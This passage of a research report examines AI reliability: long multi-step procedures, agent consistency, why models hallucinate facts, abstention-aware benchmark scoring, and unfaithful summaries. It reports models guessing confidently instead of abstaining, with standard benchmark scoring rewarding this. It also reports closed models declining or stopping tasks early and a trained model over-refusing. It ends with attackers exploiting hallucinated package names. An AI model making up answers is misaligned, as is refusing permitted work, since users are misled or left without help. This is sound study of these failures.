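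The result shows that a cheap model can carry out a very long procedure if someone else has worked out the strategy and divided the task into steps. It doesn't show that the model could have done either itself. Voting also works only when each step is small enough that the right answer is the most common one. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly on the running sum, where each vote still drew on the growing conversation.

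### Carrying numbers through 196 calls

Pai and Xian left more of the work to the model in their MD5 experiment. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in one continuous session. Tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. The procedure took 64 rounds of three calls each, plus four other calls.

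On the first hosting provider, 21 of the 34 completed runs were correct, which corresponds to about one error in 400 calls. This rate excludes the 71 runs that never produced an answer. On a second provider, both completed runs of the same model were wrong, and another 71 never produced an answer.

The errors were not independent across runs. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, but seven of the longer runs, all unsuccessful, skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. A couple also skipped rounds 24 to 31. Both gaps are the second half of a 16-round block. A vote among several runs would do little to correct a mistake that recurs in the same place.

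The most important factor was whether the harness returned the model's earlier reasoning at each turn. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible reply did not help, probably because the model had learned to find its reasoning in a separate channel. Some providers' software rejects text in that channel, so it is easy to mistake a harness fault for a limit of the model.

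Reasoning models did well on the running sum without their notes from earlier turns, but each turn in that task needed only the last reported total from the earlier work. In the MD5 task, the model also had to keep track of where it was in the procedure.

### Losing the place in a long document

Some long procedures repeat one small operation over a large document. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), an NVIDIA study, tested models on working through lines of arithmetic, sorting short lists of identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary and rearranging tables. The documents ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting input and output together. Each model received 240 documents of each length.

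| Model | Items correct at 4,000 tokens | Items correct at 128,000 tokens | Longest documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 (17.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 (4.6%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |

**These results are for models with reasoning switched off.** The researchers prompted the models not to think and scored only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They left out closed models because, in pilot runs, these often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Since written reasoning made such a difference to the running sum, the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do with normal settings.

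Here the $p^n$ formula underestimates how often a whole document is correct. A long document can contain thousands of items, so if 45% of items failed independently, we would expect no perfect documents. There were 41, which means the errors were concentrated in certain documents and tasks. At the greatest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of the arithmetic right but only 26.2% of the table items.

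Many mistakes came from the models losing their place. In the sorting task, they often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the line numbers reduced accuracy on sorting and lookup by about two thirds. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because without numbers a single skipped line can make every later line count as wrong. Willette and colleagues recommend giving every item a fixed number, saving the output in numbered chunks and dividing the work into smaller pieces.

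### Have agents become more consistent?

None of these experiments tests successive generations of models on the same long task. The closest evidence comes from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, who ran each of their 15 models five times on every task. Besides the airline customer-service tasks, they used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and similar work.

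Average accuracy improved steadily on both benchmarks, but consistency did not rise as fast. Outcomes stayed inconsistent for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably become more consistent on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The researchers turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, so much of this variation came from sources such as small rounding differences on busy servers.

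The consistency score understates progress because an agent that always fails a task gets the same score as one that always succeeds. But Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents solved more tasks at least once in five runs than they solved all five times, and this comparison doesn't have the same flaw. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so a different harness might have made the agents more consistent.

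### What a better harness can fix

A harness can number the items, save progress, return the model's earlier reasoning to it, hide old mistakes and take a vote on each step. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting all but the most recent turns let a model continue the running sum for longer. All these methods depend on someone knowing what information the next step needs. Knowing this is easy for a running sum, where the last total is enough, but much harder for a research project or a large piece of software, where a detail from the first day may matter at the end.

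Better training can address some of the rest. *R-HORIZON* (2025) linked mathematics problems into chains, where each answer supplied a number needed in the next problem, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. The problems below come from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition.

| Model and problems | One problem | Five linked problems, predicted by $p^n$ | Five linked problems, actual |
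|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

On the 2025 problems, both models did far worse than independent errors would predict. They divided their reasoning poorly among the problems, seldom went back to correct an earlier answer and often stopped before the end. A harness could avoid much of this by presenting one problem at a time, but it would not make the models better at the individual problems.

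The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. It initially solved 11.8% of chains of eight easier problems. It solved 8.4% after training on single problems and 50.6% after training on chains of four. Its accuracy on single problems was about 95% after either kind of training, so almost all of the difference came from how well it handled chains. Developers who train only on short problems may therefore see little improvement on long ones, even when a program can check every answer.

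Long procedures with exact rules do not meet the definition of a stalled task. Models have gone from completing a handful of steps without written reasoning to thousands with it, and a suitable harness has extended this to a million. The evidence for a stall is stronger for agents on open-ended tasks, whose accuracy rose over two years while their consistency across repeated attempts improved little.

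## Do models still make up facts they do not know?

A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from rules, as it can a plan or the product of two numbers. If it has not learned the date, it can only guess or abstain, and guessing produces made-up facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

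For short factual questions without web search, a model counts as reliable here if at least 95% of the answers it gives are correct. A model could meet that standard by rarely answering, so the standard is only meaningful together with the share of all questions the model answers correctly.

### Why a good text predictor must get some facts wrong

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, will inevitably make some false statements if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A base model is calibrated if each group of statements to which it assigns the same probability appears in real text about as often as those probabilities imply.

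Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text.

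A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements about the birthdays of people it has never come across. It has no information about these dates, so if it spreads that probability evenly over the calendar, 364 out of every 365 of these statements will be false, giving an error rate of 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20%.

Kalai and Vempala's original result covered only text that a model produces without a question. Kalai and colleagues extend it to questions, and to training text in which some of the replies are "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

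$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

$s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model and $s$ = 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. With a thousand examples, it gives no useful minimum because the third term is too large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above $s$, so with enough data the minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

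Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

The floor applies only to facts with no pattern behind them, so it does not make mistakes in counting letters unavoidable. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

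### Would more data or worse calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that neither giving up calibration nor training on more text is enough to prevent hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeats true training text cannot hallucinate, so every hallucination involves innovation. The harder part of their proof is showing the converse, that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it innovates.

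Their argument assumes that true statements are rare and that the training data gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. Suppose there are at most $K$ true statements in total and $|U|$ statements that the model has not seen. Each unseen statement then has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. If the model gives a share $g$ of its output to unseen statements, the expected share of false statements is at least

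$$g\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

If there are 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, an unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. If 10% of a model's output consists of unseen statements, then at least 9.99% of its output should be false, on average.

The formula does not depend on calibration, so poor calibration does not help a model unless it also produces unseen statements less often. Nor does the formula depend on the size of the training text. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's guarantee weakened as the text grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's result rules that out. More text can still reduce the number of facts a model lacks, but the model will keep making false statements as long as it produces unseen ones.

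The assumption about unseen statements fits birthdays much better than it fits most uses of language models. The sum of two random 100-digit numbers is almost certainly not in any training text, yet the best models usually get it right, because addition has a rule. Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on very simple models, which chose each word from at most the six words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a person and four language models whether the new texts they produced could be reviews. The share of texts that failed rose closely with the share that was new. This is weak evidence, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether modern models show the same relationship.

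### How abstaining avoids the floor

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though many writers have concluded from results like these that it is inevitable in general. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never makes anything up, although it is not very useful.

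That system avoids making up facts because it is a poor predictor of text, declining to answer far more often than the people who wrote the text did. Having the phrase "I don't know" available is not enough, since the formula above already allows for it in the training data, and a calibrated model would use it only about as often as it appears there. Later training has to make the model abstain more often than that.

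The floor comes only from being calibrated as a predictor of text. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low is badly calibrated in that sense, even if its confidence matches its accuracy, which is what "calibrated" usually means.

Web search can supply many missing facts, but when a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or abstain.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

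After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further and could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

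Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it made 36 false statements and the other made none.

Now let each wrong answer cost $k$ points. Answering is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$, the penalty should therefore be $k = t/(1-t)$. A penalty of 1 makes abstaining better below 50% confidence, 3 below 75%, and 9 below 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) In the example above, a penalty of 1 leaves the honest model with 60 points and cuts the guesser's score to 28.

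Some school and university entrance exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, as such exams do. A model that estimates its own chances well can then do best at every threshold. If the threshold is not stated, the instructions don't indicate how cautious to be, and whether a cautious model or one that guesses more freely looks better depends on the scoring rule.

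They also want the change made in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests of hallucination. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. A developer whose model abstains when unsure would get lower scores on all nine, and one more specialised test would do little to make up for that.

### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The models have no tools. They are told to give just the answer, and to say so if they do not know it, because admitting this is better than getting it wrong.

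Another language model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. A reply saying that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

If $c$ replies are correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the three main figures are

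$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly. The rate can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. It also rises if a model turns ten abstentions into ten correct answers, because the same number of wrong answers is then a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

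Users also learn little from the rate alone. In August 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%) on the results page for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The net score has a similar weakness. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

The current version came out in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, and each model gets one attempt at each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they have not got worse, and scores cannot be compared with those from the previous version. It has published some questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed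 by only 0.2 points, so there is no sign that leaked questions have inflated the results.

### Two models with similar scores and different habits

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) shows that the leading models behave differently when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable answered 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it did not get right, a measure called the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

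Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most Fable's 46, which means Argon's accuracy was at most about 48%. The table uses that upper limit. If Argon's accuracy was lower, it gave slightly more wrong answers, but never more than 4 per hundred questions. The last two columns show what the scores would be with heavier penalties.

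| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Abstained or partly right | Net score (penalty 1) | With a penalty of 3 | With a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (upper limit) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable and Argon could have the same net score even though Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers. The two would be equally useful to someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. But for someone checking drug doses or legal deadlines, one error might outweigh nine correct answers, so relying on Fable's unchecked answers would be worse than using no model.

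The heavier penalties are slightly unfair to Fable because its instructions did not mention any penalty, and it might abstain more if they did. Under the benchmark's own penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so many of Fable's wrong answers may have been worth attempting.

### Have successive models learned to abstain?

Results from the first version of the benchmark allow a comparison over about nine months. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

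| Model (first version of the test) | Results from | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61 | 24 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65 | 22 | 63% |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Opus 5, right answers rose by 25 per hundred questions and wrong answers fell by 7. All of that fall came from learning more facts. When Opus 5 did not know the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than the earlier model did, perhaps partly because the questions it still misses are harder to recognise as unknown. At the earlier model's rate, it would have given about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 24.

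The comparison is imperfect because Artificial Analysis (2026) has changed the grading model since the launch, most recently in August 2026, when it replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna. That update, which also changed other tests, moved most models by less than a point on the company's overall index, so it is unlikely to explain a 13-percentage-point rise in the hallucination rate. The Fable 5 result may also include some answers from Opus 4.8, an older model used as a fallback.

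On the current version of the test, Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly. These figures are close to Fable 5's, but the questions are harder, so Fable 5.1 probably knows more. Its hallucination rate of 69% does not suggest that it has become more likely to abstain.

Google's models seem to have changed more. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues named Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model with good knowledge but a high hallucination rate. By late 2026, two Gemini 4 models had rates of 4% and 11%. The questions had changed, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but rates this low are new for models that answer around half the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the worst hallucination rate in the table, while Jackson and colleagues already counted GPT-5.1 among the more reliable models.

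Google's models hallucinate at a much lower rate than Anthropic's, so current methods can reduce hallucination, at least if the developer accepts that the model will answer fewer questions. The high rate of Anthropic's models over these releases therefore does not necessarily mean that progress has stalled.

### Training a small model to abstain

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can directly teach a model to abstain from answering. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B only on mathematics problems.

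Wu and colleagues' first attempt closely followed the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Each prompt gave a confidence threshold $t$, chosen at random, and the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This did not work. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing threshold made the training signal too noisy.

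They had more success when the model stated its confidence $p$ with every answer, and a separate rule then withheld any answer whose confidence was below the user's threshold. The reward was

$$2pv - p^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the reward from the first attempt, rescaled and averaged over all thresholds. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. A model that is right 30% of the time earns an average of 0.09 by stating 30% and −0.27 by stating 90%. A model that states its confidence accurately earns $q^2$, so it still pays to get more answers right.

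Wu and colleagues tested the result on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A model whose stated confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right would score 50%.

| Model | Maths: right | Maths: separation | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: separation |
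|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 72% | 6.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, after confidence training | 39.5% | 90% | 5.8% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 70% | 54.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71% | 43.8% | 84% |

On mathematics, the small model became much better than the larger ones at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence training also raised its score slightly more than ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers and brought the score to 36.1%. The larger models had no special training for this test, only a prompt asking for their confidence.

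Some of the skill carried over to factual questions, although the training contained none. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to judge its own answers independently of how much it knows. When answers with less than 50% confidence were withheld, the trained model made the right decision on 54% of the SimpleQA questions, either answering correctly or withholding a wrong answer. The untrained model did so on 14%. But a model that withheld everything would have scored about 94%, because nearly all the answers were wrong. The trained model must still have given at least 50% confidence to a wrong answer on about 40% of the questions.

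Wu and colleagues compared models from roughly the same period, so their results cannot show whether scores on SimpleQA, or on its cleaned-up edition SimpleQA Verified, have levelled off. A plateau in accuracy on either test would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that newer models know no more facts than older ones, or that they decline to answer questions that older models would have guessed correctly.

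### Which part is forced and which part is chosen?

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. However much text a developer collects, many facts will appear in it only once or not at all, and a model cannot infer a fact that no pattern connects to others. A base model that predicts text well will make false statements because of these gaps at roughly the rate that Kalai and Vempala calculated.

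Whether users see the false statements depends on how much confidence the developer requires for an answer, which it sets directly or through the rewards used in training. Per hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and 9 fewer right ones. Carbon may know less, but it would probably have got some of those 9 right if it had answered.

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that could do this perfectly would lose none. No model in Wu and colleagues' tests came close on factual questions, so a stricter threshold always removes some correct answers too. This limit is separate from the floor, and their experiment suggests that training can reduce it.

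Developers now have a modest reason to make that trade. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which many people use to rank models, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. Under the old right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining could only lower a model's rank.

GPT-5 was far from the 95% standard for reliability in 2025. Only about 44% of its answers were right, leaving aside those that were partly right, compared with 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus. On the current questions, the figure is 76% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Gemini 4 Argon passes 95% if its accuracy is at least 43%. Progress in avoiding made-up answers to short factual questions has therefore not stalled across the field, although the most reliable models still leave a large share of the questions unanswered.

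## Do models still add false claims to summaries, long answers and code?

When models summarize an article, they still add details it does not contain and sometimes contradict it, even though everything they need is in the prompt. The minimum error rate that Kalai and Vempala derived for missing facts therefore does not apply. That rate concerns facts such as a stranger's birthday, which a model usually invents because it never learned the date.

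A summary is judged against the supplied text, even where that text is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. If a summary of that passage calls water odorless, it counts as a hallucination, although the statement is true.

Errors persist partly because a model has to merge and shorten sentences to summarize an article, and each change can alter their meaning. The model also predicts every word from both its training and the article, so a familiar association can replace an unfamiliar detail. Some tests check for this with passages about two unrelated people in the same profession, whom a model can confuse. No exact program can decide whether an article supports a sentence, so developers cannot reward accurate summaries as directly as they reward correct sums.

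For summaries, a model counts as reliable here if at least 95% of them contain no unsupported claim.

### Vectara's old and new articles

The best-known test is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Each model summarizes the same articles. HHEM, a language model that detects hallucinations, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count as errors, but the leaderboard also lists how often each model answered, so readers can spot a model that avoids difficult articles.

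The original set had 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. By 2025, the best models all had similar top scores, so the test was close to saturated. In late 2025, Vectara replaced it with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens each, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as an extract from a chip manual explaining which pins control the start-up sequence. Under the new prompt, the model must use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep its summary under 20% of the original length.

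Rates rose, as the company had intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had just been released, was at 13.6%. Models made more errors on longer and more complex articles.

By this count, Flash-Lite meets the 95% standard but the flagship models do not. The launch results come from a single date, so they cannot show whether the successors of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved during 2026. The old board's rates cannot serve as an earlier data point because its articles were easier.

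### How much of the rate is the judge's error?

To test detectors of unfaithful summaries, Bao and colleagues had 11 people, most of them specialists, label 660 summaries by ten models from 2024. They chose passages on which existing detectors disagreed most. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 58%, and HHEM-2.1 reached 56%.

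These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers left out the easy cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open version of HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 64 to 77% on three more ordinary datasets. The new leaderboard uses a later commercial version, which may do better.

A judge this unreliable could create a plateau by itself. Let $r$ be the true share of summaries with an unsupported claim, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $a$ the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

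$$m = sr + a(1-r).$$

If $a$ is 8%, a model that never makes a mistake still scores 8%. But the launch results limit how much false alarms can explain. As long as the judge flags unfaithful summaries more often than faithful ones, $m$ cannot be lower than $a$, so $a$ is at most about 3.3% on Flash-Lite's summaries. If the judge treats all models alike, false alarms account for no more than a third of a flagship's 10%. They could account for more if the judge flags faithful summaries more often when flagships write them, for example because flagships rephrase more.

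Missed errors have the opposite effect. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a March 2026 test in which a Vectara detector (version not given) raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of hallucinated answers. If the leaderboard's judge missed the same share, Flash-Lite's true rate would be about 12%, too high to meet the standard.

Tamber and colleagues built a better judge, FaithJudge, by giving a language model (o3-mini) several other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. This raised balanced accuracy on the difficult FaithBench summaries to 84%, but FaithJudge still missed 74 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. It also works only on articles that already have summaries labeled this way.

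They then used FaithJudge on newer models, with the same sources for each. The table gives the number of responses it flagged.

| Model | Summaries of FaithBench articles (of 72) | Summaries of other articles (of 150) | Answers from a passage (of 139) | Descriptions from data (of 150) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 15.9% |
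| GPT-4.5 | 27 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7.6% |

OpenAI's models improved little over three generations. With 511 responses each, the three-point difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.5 could be chance. On the FaithBench articles, people found clear, unwanted errors in 44% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries and 39% of GPT-4o's, which is also a small gain. Google's models had made more progress by 2025. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4.1 had the same overall error rate as GPT-4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 6.3%.

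For the other articles, all five models had similar numbers of summaries flagged, from 10 to 15 out of 150. This could mean that no developer had made progress on ordinary summaries, or that many of the flags were false alarms. All the rates are higher than in normal use because the researchers chose difficult articles and dropped sources on which no older model had made an error.

### Why do some small models beat the flagships?

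Small size alone does not give a model an advantage. FaithJudge flagged 28% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 16% from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Flash-Lite ranks first among many models, several of them small, and most small models are not near the top of any ranking.

Some flagship models probably score badly because they add general knowledge that isn't in the article. Bao and colleagues label an addition benign if the article does not support it but general knowledge does, and questionable if reasonable people would disagree about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, ranking fourth of ten. When questionable and benign additions were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a benign addition breaks the instructions, but it harms readers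 less than a false one.

Reasoning models may be especially prone to this. On the old leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Cryptonewz's *DeepSeek-R1 Hallucinates 4x More Than V3* reports these figures and the company's diagnosis that R1 tends to "overhelp". The gap was similar on the new articles, with R1 above 10% and DeepSeek-V3.2 among the models with the lowest rates.

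Longer summaries are also more likely to count as hallucinated, because one unsupported statement is enough. If each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of five-statement summaries contain an error, compared with 11% of twelve-statement ones. A model could avoid hallucination entirely by copying sentences from the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Their test does not measure whether a summary is useful.

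### When one false claim follows another

Longer conversations give errors more chances to spread. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of conversations with several turns, checks models' claims against the full text of sources, including PDFs. It found that the leading commercial models still struggle with the tasks, even with web search, and that models hallucinate more in later turns. Search can supply the right material, but the model still has to report it accurately, as it does in a summary.

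In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how errors build up within a single long answer. The experiments used 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families. The models answered from memory, with written reasoning switched off, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. The table shows results for Qwen3 models on open-ended factual questions. Values in the fourth column are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the starting rate by the reported rise.

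| Qwen3 model | Claims unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Claims unsupported at the end | Claims supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 37% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 65% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 75% |

The paper's title refers to the third column. The largest model's error rate more than doubles over an answer, while the smallest model's barely rises. But the largest model is more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest is at the start. Larger models are no better at staying as accurate as they were at the beginning.

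One reason may be that false claims lead to more false claims. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported one (1.08 times as many). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and about 50% (1.71 times as many). The first error may not cause the second, since both may come from an obscure part of the topic. Chakrabarti found the same pattern after excluding answers whose claims were all right or all wrong, which removes some of the effect of obscurity but not all of it.

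A further experiment tried to establish a cause. Chakrabarti compared the probability $p_M$ that a model gives each possible next token with the probability $p_O$ from a stronger model, and defined their disagreement as $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$. Averaging over the tokens the model might choose,

$$E[\delta^2] = (E[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

Chakrabarti interprets the first term as what the model does not know and the second, which the paper calls risk, as the danger of picking one token at random. After a model's first false claim, the experimenter adjusted its probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, this removed 35 to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer.

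Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the adjustment uses that model's probabilities at every step where it applies. In the running-sum experiment described earlier, Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, which gives cleaner evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned in writing, so flagship reasoning models may not have the problem Chakrabarti describes to the same degree.

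The study also suggests why abstention may not prevent such chains. A model's uncertainty jumps at the first false claim and halves within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, involves sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they differ in meaning. Its signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. For example, a model that has already invented a person's university may give consistent answers about what that person studied there.

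### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install packages, which are code that others have published in a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice will then install that code.

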